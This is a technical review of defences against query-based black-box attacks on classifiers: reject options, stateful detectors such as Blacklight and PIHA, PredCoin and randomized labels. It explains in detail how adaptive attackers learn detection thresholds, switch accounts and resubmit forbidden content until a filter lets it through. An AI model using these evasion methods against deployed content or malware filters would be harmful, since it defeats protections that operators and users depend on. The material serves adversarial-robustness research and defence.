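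An operator can make answers persistent by storing the first answer for each input and reusing it. The learner then has to compare the answers to different but related inputs. This can work well against random errors. Angluin and colleagues cite a method by Ron and Rubinfeld that learns finite automata despite a high rate of random persistent errors. Learners can tolerate far fewer errors if an adversary chooses where they go.

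For images, storing the exact input gives little protection. An attacker can change one pixel slightly and get a new random answer, so the operator would have to give the same wrong answer for all nearby images. That creates a new boundary where the wrong answers begin, and an attacker can search for that too.

### Rejections that depend on the input

A rejection may give an attacker more information than a truthful label if rejections become more frequent near the boundary, as in the example from Yan and colleagues. The comparison so far has left this out by treating a rejection as missing information. Suppose the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the attacker knows that the classifier rejects any input within 1/6 of it. If the attacker queries 0.5, a rejection means the boundary is in the middle third, and a label shows which outer third contains it. All three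 answers are equally likely, so each gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Without the reject option, the same query would give 1 bit.

Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017), in *When Not to Classify*, claimed that rejecting an attacker's query can leak the least information "in certain scenarios", and gave model copying as an example. They didn't prove or test this. The claim makes sense for the copying attack they were criticizing, which sent inputs drawn at random from the whole input space. Such inputs look nothing like real data, so an attacker who knows there is an outlier detector will expect a rejection and learn almost nothing from it. True labels for the same inputs would help the attacker map the classifier's decision boundary.

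The claim is much less convincing if the trigger is closeness to the boundary. Gaikwad, an independent researcher, argues in the September 2026 preprint *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* that this is the worst kind of trigger against an attacker who is trying to learn the classifier.

### Rejecting at random or near the boundary

Gaikwad considers a two-class filter that may reject a fixed share of ordinary traffic, say 30%, and must otherwise answer truthfully. One rule rejects each query with 30% probability, whatever the input. The other rejects every input within a distance δ of the boundary, with δ chosen so that 30% of ordinary traffic lies within it.

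The better rule depends on the attacker. Someone who already knows the classifier may want the filter to accept an input that only just qualifies. If the zone is wide enough, the boundary rule rejects every such input, while the random rule lets 70% of them through. Someone who doesn't know the classifier wants to build a copy. Let ε be the share of ordinary inputs on which the copy may disagree with the original. Let d be the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the family of possible classifiers can label in every combination. The preprint gives these query counts for the copier:

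- Θ(d/ε) under the random rule, for the least favourable distribution of ordinary inputs
- Θ(d log(1/ε)) under the boundary rule

Θ means that the count grows in proportion to the expression, ignoring constants and, here, some logarithmic factors. For d = 10, the expressions come to 1,000 and about 66 when ε = 0.01, and to 10,000 and about 100 when ε = 0.001.

The gap disappears in easier cases. The general query count for the random rule includes a number between 1 and 1/ε, called the disagreement coefficient, which is low when labels alone quickly narrow down the possible boundaries. For linear classifiers and well-behaved data, such as data with a bell-shaped distribution, the coefficient is a constant, so the two rules require about the same number of queries.

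The gap is also doubtful in the harder cases. The attack on the boundary rule is a binary search along d directions. Each label halves an interval, and a rejection ends the search in that direction because the boundary must be within δ. The theorem requires δ to be no larger than roughly ε, so rejections come only at the very end, and truthful labels provide nearly all the information. The attacker can get those labels under the random rule too by repeating each rejected query or shifting it slightly, which takes about 1.43 times as many queries at a 30% rejection rate.

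Gaikwad concedes that labels are enough in one dimension but maintains that the gap remains elsewhere. The proof of the higher count, d/ε, uses a few rare inputs whose labels the attacker has to learn, and assumes that a query rarely lands on any of them. But the attacker in this model can send any input, so they could query these inputs one by one. The higher count therefore seems right for an attacker who has to draw queries from ordinary traffic, but the preprint doesn't establish it for one who can choose inputs freely, as attackers on an open interface usually can.

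The condition on δ also limits how far the result applies to a real filter. If the boundary is a point on a line and ordinary inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, rejecting 30% of them makes δ equal to 0.15, far larger than an ε of 0.01. Gaikwad notes that rejections tend to hide the boundary here, because every input close to it gets the same response.

An attacker can still locate the boundary if the buffer zone has sharp edges. In the earlier example, the boundary was at 0.30 and the classifier rejected everything from 0.25 to 0.35. The attacker searches once for the point where "cat" turns into a rejection and again for the point where the rejection turns into "dog". The boundary is halfway between these points, so finding it takes about twice as many queries as usual. An attacker who only wants an accepted adversarial example can skip the first search. Blurred edges make both searches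 less precise.

### Why neither rule is always more informative

In the statistician David Blackwell's sense, one way of answering is at least as informative as another if someone who sees only the first set of answers could turn them into the second using a fixed procedure, which may involve randomness. Whatever the attacker's goal, they can then do at least as well with the first.

This ranking of random rejections and random wrong answers holds as long as p is at most ½. An attacker who gets rejections can replace each one with a coin toss, which gives an overall error rate of p/2. The attacker can then reverse some answers at random to raise that rate to p. Random rejections at rate p are therefore never worse for the attacker than random wrong answers at the same rate.

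Gaikwad proves that no such ranking exists between the random rule and the boundary rule when the filter rejects less than half of ordinary traffic. The argument covers both directions:

- From boundary to random: just inside the zone, the boundary rule always rejects, but the random rule gives the true label 70% of the time. The procedure would have to turn a rejection into "accept" 70% of the time to be right on one side of the boundary, and into "block" 70% of the time to be right on the other. The two shares add up to 140%.
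- From random to boundary: take an input just below 0.25. It has the same label whether the boundary is at 0.25 or 0.75, so the random rule's answers are equally likely in both cases. The boundary rule rejects the input in the first case and labels it in the second. No procedure can create a difference that its inputs don't contain.

So each rule reveals something that the other hides. The result doesn't quantify the difference or make the d/ε count valid.

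The experiments don't settle the matter either. Gaikwad copied linear classifiers on seven tasks with tables, images and text. One attacker got only labels for random queries. Another also got the closest input on the other side of the boundary, and needed between 5 and 200 times fewer queries to reach 2% disagreement with the original classifier. On census income data, after 200 queries, the first attacker's copy had 9.5% disagreement and the second's had 1.8%. ActiveThief, a published attack that chooses its queries but gets only labels, reached 5.3%. However, the attacker didn't get rejections in any of these copying tests, and an exact point across the boundary gives far more information than a rejection.

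A separate test did use rejections, against attackers who knew the classifier and had up to 50 queries. The attackers always succeeded under the random rule and never under the boundary rule. However, the random rule rejected 30% of queries, while the boundary rule's zone covered about 90% of the pool of ordinary inputs, so an honest user would rarely have got an answer under the boundary rule.

All of this theory assumes two classes. With more than two, a rejection near a boundary shows the attacker that another class is close, but not which one. Gaikwad doesn't know whether the gap remains in that case.

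### A classifier with a secret code

An operator could also try to make both labels and rejections depend on something the attacker doesn't know. Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, propose a classifier with secret coin tosses that play the part of a cryptographic key. They build it from M small two-class networks:

1. For each network, toss a coin for every class to put it in group + or group −. Train the network to tell the two groups apart.
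2. Write down which group each class got in each network. These M signs are the class's codeword.
3. For each query, run all M networks and compare their outputs with every codeword. If the nearest codeword differs in fewer than r × M places, return its class. Otherwise reject.

The attacker may know the training data and the training method, but not the coin tosses. The operator makes the tosses only once, so the same input always gets the same answer, and repeating a query doesn't help.

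Suppose M is 100 and r is 0.1. Two random codewords differ in about half their places, so "cat" and "dog" differ in about 50. To get a picture of a cat classified as a dog, an attacker must bring the outputs within 9 places of the codeword for "dog". A change that fools half of the 50 networks that separate cats from dogs leaves the outputs about 25 places from both codewords, so the classifier rejects the picture.

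The security proof rests on an assumption about a single network of this type. It says that any change small enough to count as an attack has a certain chance δ of failing against a network that puts the two classes in different groups, as long as the attacker doesn't know how the network groups the others. Shi and colleagues don't prove this. If it holds, and the networks fail independently, the probability of reaching a given wrong class is at most

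exp(−2M(δ/2 − r)²)

when δ/2 is larger than r. For δ = 0.4 and r = 0.1, the bound is 13.5% with 100 networks and about two in a billion with 1,000. For δ = 0.2, there is no guarantee at all. Nor can the operator make r as small as they like, because r has to exceed the ordinary error rate of one network or the classifier will reject too many honest queries.

The proof must also show that the answers don't reveal the code. Its central lemma is that an answer almost never depends on any single network. With ten classes, 100 networks and r = 0.1, the lemma gives a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ per query that it does.

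That figure treats all possible patterns of outputs as equally likely, but the outputs for an ordinary picture of a cat lie close to the codeword for "cat". If each network independently gets such pictures wrong 5% of the time, then for about 3% of them exactly 9 of the other 99 networks disagree with the codeword, and the last network's output determines whether the result is "cat" or a rejection. The lemma doesn't rule out that an attacker could recover the code from queries like these, though this doesn't prove that one could.

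The theorem is also limited to queries that the attacker fixes in advance. It does not cover interval-halving or HopSkipJump, which choose each query based on earlier answers. An attacker could choose queries the same way to find where a label turns into a rejection.

Shi and colleagues checked their assumption with 40 networks on CIFAR-10. It held for most pairs of classes, but it failed for many images when the attacker's target was "frog". The networks seemed to learn to recognize frogs separately, whatever else was in the same group. The researchers also tested the whole classifier, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, against attackers who trained a substitute over ten rounds of queries. It did well when r was small. But the attack software couldn't handle rejections, so the attackers trained their substitutes on a version of the classifier that always returned a class. The researchers applied the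 rejection rule only when they scored the finished attacks, so no attacker in these tests could learn from a rejection.

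## What do rejections reveal when they depend on earlier queries?

A stateful defence checks whether each query resembles earlier ones, whereas the triggers described so far use only the current query. An attacker who runs HopSkipJump sends hundreds of copies of one picture with slightly different noise, but most honest users send unrelated pictures. This difference lets the defence detect an attack in progress even if each query looks harmless on its own.

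A rejection from such a defence means that the query was too similar to an earlier one, and attackers have used that information. The rejection may have nothing to do with the classifier's decision boundary.

### The parts of a stateful defence

Feng and colleagues describe these defences as a series of steps that run on every query:

1. A feature extractor turns the query into a compact description, such as a short list of numbers.
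2. A similarity procedure compares this description with those in the query store, which holds the descriptions of earlier queries. The result is the distance to the nearest one, or an average over several.
3. The defence adds the new description to the store.
4. If the distance is below a threshold, the query counts as a collision.
5. An action function responds. Without a collision, the user gets the classifier's answer. After a collision, the defence rejects the query or bans the account.

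The design goes back to Chen, Carlini and Wagner's *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). A small rotation changes most of a picture's pixels, but a person still sees the same picture, so they trained a feature extractor, a network that gives similar descriptions to pictures that look alike. Storing these descriptions takes less space than storing the pictures and avoids keeping copies of what users sent.

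For each query, their defence computes the average distance to the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account. If that average falls below a threshold, the query counts as a collision and the operator cancels the account. They set the threshold so that 0.1% of the training images would cause a collision if someone sent them all in random order.

Two later defences, Blacklight (2022) and PIHA (2023), compare each query with those of all users. Blacklight first rounds the pixel values so coarsely that most slight changes disappear. It then converts each short stretch of pixels into a hash, a code that is the same for identical data and completely different otherwise. It keeps 50 hashes per picture, and two pictures collide if about half of their hashes match. PIHA uses a perceptual hash, which changes only slightly when the picture does. IIoT-SDA, the fourth defence that Feng and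 colleagues tested, protects a malware classifier for industrial devices.

| Defence | Compares a query with | Distance measured to | After a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Carlini and Wagner | the same account's queries | 50 nearest, averaged | bans the account |
| IIoT-SDA | the same account's queries | 11 nearest | rejects the query |
| Blacklight | all users' queries | the nearest | rejects the query |
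| PIHA | all users' queries | the nearest | rejects the query |

Stateful defences can't detect an adversarial example that an attacker builds on a substitute model and sends only once. Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026) note in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that these defences aren't designed for that case.

### Why account bans fail

If the operator bans accounts, the difficulty of an attack depends on how many accounts it uses up. Chen and colleagues assumed that each account is somewhat hard to obtain, for example because it requires a valid credit card or phone number. But their defence triggers only after about 50 similar queries from one account, and the attacker can use the answers to all of them.

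Feng and colleagues ran ordinary attacks against this defence and opened a new account after each ban. All six attacks succeeded on at least 98% of the images. On average, HopSkipJump needed 1,063 queries and 21 accounts, SurFree (a faster label-only attack) needed 146 queries and 3 accounts, and Square Attack needed 67 queries and 2 accounts. The number of accounts is roughly the number of queries divided by 50, so the defence gets weaker as attacks get faster, even if the attacker does nothing to avoid detection. Banning accounts after fewer similar queries would also ban more honest users.

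Bans may work better against model copying. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, mention a defence called SEAT that can force an attacker to create up to 65 accounts to copy one model. This result applies to copying attacks that make each new query by slightly changing an old one. An attacker who sends unrelated ordinary pictures wouldn't cause the same collisions.

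A global store stops an attacker from evading detection by switching accounts, because the defence compares queries from the new account with those from the old ones. The store can't grow forever, so Blacklight empties it about once a day. Its developers estimated that an attacker who paused at each collision until the next reset would need about three years to complete even the fastest successful attack.

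Because the store is global, someone who gets a rejection on their first query can infer that another user has probably sent a similar picture since the last reset. An honest user who sends the same picture twice will also get a rejection the second time, because one match is enough for a collision.

### What accepted and rejected queries disclose

In the line search from the first section, a rejection unrelated to the boundary used up one query and gave the attacker no information. With a stateful defence, such a rejection gives the attacker information about the trigger. The defence rejects a query that is too close to one in its store, so accepted and rejected queries together reveal roughly where the similarity threshold lies. The attacker can then keep later queries just different enough to pass, without knowing which defence is running or what its settings are.

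The operator can make this signal harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues suggest delaying a ban by a random number of queries so that the attacker can't tell which query caused it, although the attacker keeps getting truthful answers until the ban takes effect. Returning random labels instead of rejections would also obscure the signal, but it would make the service worse for honest users.

Feng and colleagues published the main test of rejections as feedback in 2023. They ran six attacks against the four defences, with 100 samples per setting and up to 100,000 queries per sample. Against Blacklight, the standard versions of all six attacks had a 0% success rate, as its developers had reported, but these attackers stopped at the first rejection. The table gives the results for two more persistent attackers. The first replaced each rejected query with another but didn't adjust to the threshold.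 The second also learned from the rejections. The numbers in brackets are average query counts for successful attacks.

| Attack | Uses | CIFAR-10, persistent | CIFAR-10, learning | ImageNet, persistent | ImageNet, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | scores | 0% | 99% (1,540) | 0% | 100% (10,551) |
| Square Attack | scores | 0% | 93% (218) | 0% | 84% (173) |
| HopSkipJump | labels | 0% | 82% (1,615) | 0% | 50% (27,620) |
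| QEBA | labels | 0% | 98% (1,294) | 0% | 50% (37,924) |
| SurFree | labels | 79% | 81% (145) | 71% | 93% (1,006) |
| Boundary Attack | labels | 7% | 98% (3,302) | 28% | 38% (4,262) |

The value of the feedback is clearest for NES, which estimates the slope of the loss from scores. On CIFAR-10, NES failed when the attacker merely persisted after rejections, but succeeded on 99% of the images when the attacker knew the threshold. It then needed about 1,540 queries, compared with about 900 against a classifier without a defence. In a repeat of the test on 1,000 images, it succeeded on 96%.

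On CIFAR-10, SurFree reached 79% success just by continuing after rejections, and learning the threshold added only two percentage points. Blacklight's perfect record against SurFree therefore depended mostly on attackers giving up at the first rejection.

Blacklight gave better protection on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, when the attacker saw only labels. Three of the four label-only attacks succeeded on at most half of the images. Two of those three, HopSkipJump and QEBA, were also targeted attacks, which are harder. PIHA gave less protection on the same images, with success rates of 91% for HopSkipJump and 96% for QEBA. For every combination of defence and dataset, at least one attack had a success rate of 99% or more.

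Before 2023, the usual adaptive test was query blinding, which Chen, Carlini and Wagner introduced along with their defence. The attacker disguises each query with a random transformation and tries to infer from the answer what the original query would have returned. This mostly failed in Feng and colleagues' tests too. With blinding, Square Attack succeeded on up to 35% of the samples, and every other attack succeeded on fewer than 5%. A transformation strong enough to avoid collisions also makes the answers too imprecise to guide the attack, so defences that had passed this test looked much safer than they were. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) concludes that the balance between robustness and clean accuracy can be measured reliably only with a properly adaptive attacker.

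The defence also added little to the attacker's costs. Feng and colleagues calculated these from commercial prices at the time, $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries. NES on CIFAR-10 cost less than $1 extra per adversarial example against Blacklight. The largest increase, for HopSkipJump on ImageNet, was about $18.

That upper figure is probably too low, because it covers only successful attacks. HopSkipJump failed on half the ImageNet pictures, and a failed attempt that uses the whole budget of 100,000 queries costs $100 to $150. An attacker who needs one particular picture to work may never succeed. The estimate also assumes that rejected queries cost no more than accepted ones, which is true only if the operator takes no further action.

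### Why a stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem

Counting less similar queries as collisions did not stop the attacks. Blacklight's threshold is a distance between 0 and 1, and its default of 0.5 means that about half of the hashes must match. Feng and colleagues raised it to 0.7, where about 30% is enough. On roughly a million small photographs, the false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. A service with a million honest queries a day would reject about 7,000 more of them. Every attack still succeeded on more than 63% of the images, because the attackers learned the new threshold and spread their queries further apart.

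Other changes did no better. With new settings for the hashes, every attack still had a success rate of at least 80%. NES succeeded on 99% and 96% of the images against two other perceptual hashes, one of them Facebook's PDQ. Square Attack still succeeded on 95% of the images against Blacklight and PIHA together, and combining defences also adds up their false positives. In a preliminary test on film reviews, Blacklight cut the success rate of a word-substitution attack from 100% to 0%. An adaptive version of the attack brought the rate back to 78%, though it had to change a fifth of the words on average.

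Hooda and colleagues tried to derive a limit on how well any defence of this type can do. Suppose an attack query is x + δ, where x is a picture already in the store and δ is random noise with standard deviation β in each pixel. The feature extractor H must roughly preserve distances, so that for any two inputs

K_L‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖H(x₁) − H(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U‖x₁ − x₂‖

for two positive constants K_L and K_U. Let τ be the threshold, M the average distance between two honest inputs, and α the probability that two honest inputs collide. The argument then has four steps:

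1. The defence detects the attack query only if H(x) and H(x + δ) are at most τ apart. By the left-hand inequality, this requires ‖δ‖ ≤ τ/K_L.
2. By the right-hand inequality, two honest inputs always collide if they are at most τ/K_U apart. A share 1 − α of honest pairs don't collide, so at least that many are further apart than τ/K_U.
3. If the average distance is M, at most a share M × K_U/τ of the pairs can be that far apart. So 1 − α can't exceed this share, which means that τ is at most K_U × M/(1 − α).
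4. Putting this value of τ into step 1 gives the limit:

detection rate ≤ probability that ‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U/K_L) × M/(1 − α)

The limit falls as the attacker adds more noise and rises with the false positive rate. But it is very loose, so the theorem doesn't rule out a detector that catches nearly every practical attack. K_U is never smaller than K_L, so the right-hand side is always at least M. The limit therefore stays close to 100% until the noise is about as large as the difference between two unrelated pictures, and a picture with that much noise would be hard to recognize. Realistic false positive rates hardly change the limit, since 1/(1 − α) is 1.002 at a rate of 0.2% and 1.009 at 0.9%.

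The measurements are better evidence for the trade-off. Hooda and colleagues varied the thresholds of Blacklight and PIHA and found that catching more attack queries always meant more false positives. The trade-off got worse as the noise increased. On ImageNet, both defences did poorly once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 1% of the pixel range.

More noise also hurt the attacker in the same experiments, because directions estimated from noisier queries raised the classifier's loss less. This fits the higher query counts that Feng and colleagues found against Blacklight. Hooda and colleagues also give a theorem for this effect, but it can't be right as stated. It implies that the estimate is close in size to the true slope, but the estimate it uses shrinks towards zero as the noise does.

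### Detectors that use the whole sequence

Most replies since 2023 have looked for a sign of attack that remains when the attacker spreads the queries out. In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) build a graph by linking each new query to the most similar earlier ones. During an attack like HopSkipJump, the graph grows in a regular pattern. A cluster forms around the current point while the attacker estimates a direction, and another forms around the new point after the attacker takes a step. Honest queries produce scattered links. A quick statistical check clears most honest queries, and a neural network that takes graphs as input examines the rest.

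In tests on four image datasets, this reduced the success rate of Feng and colleagues' adaptive attack to 4.08%, compared with 77.63% for Blacklight and 87.72% for PIHA. The false positive rate was 0.04%. The researchers tested two adaptive strategies, query blinding and the method that learns from rejections. But other researchers had developed both against defences that compare one query with its nearest neighbours, and neither tries to disguise the shape of a graph. The 4.08% is therefore good evidence that the defence works against the 2023 attack, but much weaker evidence that it would work against an attacker who has studied it.

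*AdvQDet* (2024) still compares individual queries but uses a better feature extractor, built on the image encoder of CLIP, a large model trained on captioned pictures. Six attacks that learned from rejections had a success rate of 0%, and the defence detected them within three queries on average. Without a defence, the same attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time. The tests also included attackers who knew every detail of the detector, though not of the classifier behind it. These results suggest that Feng and colleagues' finding depends partly on how crude the feature extractor is. If two queries collide whenever a person would recognize the same picture in both, the attacker has few queries that avoid a collision without being too distorted to help.

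The detector in *Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) examines updates, the changes from one query to the next, instead of the queries themselves. It learns patterns in how similar successive updates are. An attacker can avoid a collision by making each update larger, but the updates still come from the same search procedure and may keep the same pattern of similarity. Whether they do depends on how freely the attacker can vary the procedure.

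#### Scores that change in step

Honest users sometimes send near-identical pictures too, for example frames from a security camera. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, use the classifier's scores to separate these users from attackers. The operator can see the scores even if the interface returns only labels. Their method has two phases:

1. Find groups of similar queries with a deliberately low bar. The comparison includes secret random choices, which make the threshold harder to learn.
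2. Once a group has at least 15 queries, take the class that the first one received and follow its score through the group. A statistical test, the Ljung–Box test, checks whether each score is related to the ones before it. If it is, the group counts as an attack.

In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift as the attacker approaches the decision boundary. Scores for camera frames should go up and down without this drift.

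Over five attacks, the method detected 100% of the attack queries on average, with false positive rates of 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet. Blacklight's false positive rates in the same tests were 31% and 42%, far above the 0.2% that Feng and colleagues measured. Most of the difference comes from the honest traffic, because Lee and colleagues included 2,000 camera frames among their 7,000 honest queries and Blacklight flagged most of the frames. When they tuned Blacklight to avoid false positives, it caught only 67% of attack queries on CIFAR-10 and 54% on ImageNet. So a false positive rate measured on unrelated photographs is a poor guide to the rate on a service that handles video.

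The evidence on adaptive attackers is thin. Lee and colleagues tested a new defence against versions of HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack that learned from rejections, using 20 images from each dataset. Neither attack succeeded on any image within 50,000 queries. But on CIFAR-10 both attacks also failed on every image against Blacklight, whereas Feng and colleagues had measured success rates of 82% and 98% against it. The attacks in the newer test were evidently weaker on those images, so their failure there is little evidence that the new defence works. The ImageNet results are more informative, because the same attacks beat Blacklight on 35% and 55% of the images.

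The test also covered only the first phase, and nobody in these experiments tried to hide the trend in the scores. An attacker who could do that wouldn't need to avoid the similarity check, because a group counts as an attack only if both phases flag it.

The method can also be too slow to stop an attack. On average, it needed up to 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and up to 45 on ImageNet. That is early enough to stop HopSkipJump, but the label-only attack of Liu and colleagues often succeeds within 50 queries if there is no defence. In a separate test, a version of that attack succeeded on 41% to 43% of images within 100 queries against an ImageNet classifier protected by Blacklight. Blacklight detected none of the attempts, so there were no rejections to learn from and hiding them would have made no difference.

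## What happens when the classifier returns a wrong class on purpose?

A stateful defence that returns a wrong class after a collision gives the attacker no rejection to learn from, but the operator must choose which wrong class to return. That choice affects how easily the attacker notices the deception.

### Choosing the wrong class

Suppose a picture of a cat sets off the trigger in a classifier with ten classes. The interface could pick its answer in any of these ways:

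- Fresh random class: it draws one of the ten classes at random, and draws again if the same picture comes back.
- Keyed class: it combines the picture with a secret key to pick a class. The same picture always gets the same answer, but nobody without the key can predict it.
- Second-best class: it returns the class with the second-highest score, perhaps "dog".
- Planted decoy: the operator has trained the network to give a certain class to any picture that contains a certain pattern. An attack that stumbles on the pattern gets that class.

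If the defence picks a new random class for each query, an attacker can detect it by sending the same picture again, because an ordinary classifier always gives the same input the same label. With ten classes, each repeat matches the first answer with probability 1/10, so two repeats expose the defence 99% of the time. The wrong class then hides no more than a rejection would.

A keyed class always passes this test but is vulnerable to a variant. If the attacker changes one pixel by one brightness level, the key produces a new answer, so three nearly identical pictures again agree with probability 1/100. An undefended classifier gives such pictures the same label unless they lie near the decision boundary, where the labels usually alternate between two classes rather than ten.

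The second-best class is a more believable wrong answer, because an attacker expects to see both labels near the boundary between cats and dogs. But if the interface always returned the second-best class near the boundary, the attacker could reverse every answer. Returning it half the time avoids this. Three identical queries then all return the same label with probability 1/4, so the attacker needs a few more repeats to detect the randomness. The answers also reveal which class came second, information that a hard-label interface normally doesn't give.

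A planted decoy passes both tests because the network actually computes the wrong class for the pattern. Repeated queries return the same class, and nearby pictures mostly do too.

With a stateful trigger, the repetition test is harder to interpret. Repeating a query causes a collision because the repeat is identical to an earlier query, so the second and third answers would be random even if the first was truthful. The attacker learns that there is a defence, but not whether the first answer was right.

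Feng and colleagues suggest that an attacker could look at the distribution of answers instead. They didn't test this, but it could work as follows. The attacker sends noisy copies of a picture that is obviously a cat. If the classifier responds to a collision by picking uniformly from ten classes, it returns something other than "cat" 90% of the time. So if 45% of the copies get another label, about half of them collided. The attacker then increases the noise until nearly all the copies come back as "cat". Their attack on stateful defences tunes itself using the share of queries that collide, so an estimate of that share might be enough.

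### PredCoin

Guo, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2021), in *PredCoin*, built a defence around the second-best class. It targets the direction estimate, on which HopSkipJump spends most of its queries. PredCoin keeps no record of earlier queries. It processes each one like this:

1. The classifier computes its scores as usual.
2. A small second network takes the three highest scores, in descending order, and estimates how likely the query is to be part of a direction estimate.
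3. If the result is below a threshold, the interface returns the top class.
4. Otherwise the interface tosses a coin and returns either the top class or the second-best one.

The researchers first tried training the second network on the pictures themselves, but it was right at most 71% of the time on CIFAR-10. Training it on class scores worked much better, probably because the top two scores are almost tied near the boundary, while one class usually dominates for an ordinary picture. The network then missed 2.4% of HopSkipJump's queries and flagged 2.2% of ordinary pictures. It missed 8.8% of the queries from Boundary Attack, an older label-only method.

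The coin toss works because HopSkipJump averages its answers. If φ is the sign it gives each shifted copy (+1 for a wrong class, −1 otherwise), its estimate of the direction is

(1/B) × Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b

where x is the point on the boundary, u_1 to u_B are random directions and δ is the size of the shifts. If a coin toss decides whether to reverse φ, its expected value is ½φ − ½φ = 0. The sum then tends towards zero instead of pointing across the boundary.

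Queries that the trigger misses still get truthful answers. If the trigger misses a random 2.4% of all queries, the share p of flipped answers is 0.488. By the formula 1/(1 − 2p)², the attacker then needs about 1,700 times as many copies for an equally good estimate.

Guo and colleagues tested four label-only attacks on 1,000 pictures per dataset. The table gives the median change to a picture after 50,000 queries, measured as the straight-line distance over all pixels. A larger change is easier to notice.

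| Attack | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, PredCoin | ImageNet, undefended | ImageNet, PredCoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 0.13 | 1.12 | 2.71 | 10.18 |
| Sign-OPT | 0.10 | 1.52 | 0.91 | 9.20 |
| SFA | 0.13 | 2.40 | 2.30 | 39.05 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.84 | 7.21 |

PredCoin gives substantial protection in every row, but it doesn't stop HopSkipJump altogether. When the researchers instead measured the largest change to any one pixel on CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump's median fell from 6.5% of the brightness range after 30,000 queries to 4.3%, or about 11 of 255 levels, after 50,000, so the attack was still making progress. At 50,000 queries, more than half of the attempts would fail under the common cap of 8 levels, but at least half would succeed under a cap of 5% of the range. Without PredCoin, the median was about 1.5 levels.

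PredCoin lowered accuracy for honest users by 0.17 percentage points on MNIST, 0.36 on the traffic signs of GTSRB, 1.16 on CIFAR-10 and 6.31 on ImageNet, where accuracy started at 73%. Since PredCoin changes only half of the answers it flags, it must have flagged at least an eighth of the honest pictures on ImageNet. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more, between 7.75 and 9.37 points, though one version of it protected better against HopSkipJump when measured by straight-line distance. PredCoin is much easier to add, because the operator can attach it to an existing network after less than half an hour of training.

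#### Attackers who know about PredCoin

Guo and colleagues also tested adaptive attackers who knew how PredCoin works and had the parameters of its second network. Some tried to make each shift just large enough to avoid the trigger, but this was possible for only about 6% of the shifts, and larger shifts also give a worse estimate of the direction. Most attacks did worse with this adaptation than without it, except SFA, an evolutionary attack, when the researchers measured the change by straight-line distance.

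Repeating each query was more effective. PredCoin became less effective as the number of repeats rose, and with five or more it no longer caused enough uncertainty to disrupt the attack. Repeating a flagged query helps the attacker by showing that the answers differ. A majority vote can't explain the result, because both classes are equally common among those answers.

Suppose the original cat is at 0 on a line, the boundary with "dog" is at 0.30, and the trigger fires between 0.28 and 0.32. The classifier always returns "cat" below 0.28 and "dog" above 0.32, and in between it returns either label with equal probability. Five identical queries in that strip all return the same label with probability 1/16, so an attacker can usually tell whether a point is inside the strip, and can then find its edges. The attacker can also estimate a direction at an edge, because shifted copies that land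 outside the strip always get the same label, while half of those that land inside get a different one.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that several published randomized defences added almost no protection against PopSkipJump, their attack that estimates how label probabilities change near the boundary. PredCoin is harder to attack this way because those probabilities are constant inside the strip, but they still change at its edges.

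Guo and colleagues replied to the repetition attack that identical queries are easy to detect, though detecting them would require a record of earlier queries, which PredCoin otherwise avoids. They also replied that the resulting adversarial examples fool the classifier only half the time.

They also proposed a fix that replaces the coin toss with a property of the picture. The defence adds up the outputs of the classifier's first layer and returns the second-best class if the last digit of the sum is even, or the top class if it is odd. The same picture always gets the same answer, so repeating queries no longer helped HopSkipJump, although SFA still did well by straight-line distance. The accuracy loss rose slightly, to about 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.7 on ImageNet.

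This makes the answer a keyed class, with the first layer as the key, so an attacker should be able to detect it by submitting slightly different pictures. These tests repeated only identical queries, so they did not check this. The key also may not be secret, because the researchers promote PredCoin as an addition to publicly available networks, and an attacker who recognizes the network could compute the same sum.

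### Errors without any change to the input

Feng and colleagues raise a different objection to random labels. If a stateful defence answers collisions with a random label, an attacker can send an unchanged picture twice, and the second answer will probably be wrong (nine times out of ten with ten classes). If an adversarial example is formally defined by whatever label the interface returns, the unchanged picture qualifies as one.

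PredCoin's tests give some indirect support to this objection. When Guo and colleagues set the threshold so low that nearly every picture set off the trigger, accuracy fell by at least 10 points and the median change an attacker needed was at most 0.16, hardly more than without a defence. The likely reason is that pictures with little or no change were already getting wrong classes. The defence worked well only when the threshold was high enough that most ordinary pictures didn't set off the trigger.

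How much a deliberately wrong label helps an attacker depends on their goal. Someone designing a sticker that makes cars misread a road sign needs an error that other cars will also make. A random label returned after a collision depends on the query store and a random draw rather than on the image, so another car would read the same sign correctly. The attacker can't use this error, even though it meets the formal definition.

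It's different if the answer triggers an action. Suppose a content filter publishes whatever it labels "permitted" and answers collisions with a coin toss. Someone who sends the same forbidden post five more times has a 97% chance of getting at least one "permitted". One is enough to publish the post, so the attacker doesn't need to reproduce the error. A malware scanner with two classes would have the same problem.

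If each attempt has an independent chance q of a useful error, the chance of at least one in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. At q = 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a deployment problem that makes randomized defences less secure than deterministic ones. It recommends avoiding randomness where possible in defences against attackers who have the parameters. The same formula weakens the reply that PredCoin's attackers end up with examples that work only half the time, because an attacker who can send such an example five times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

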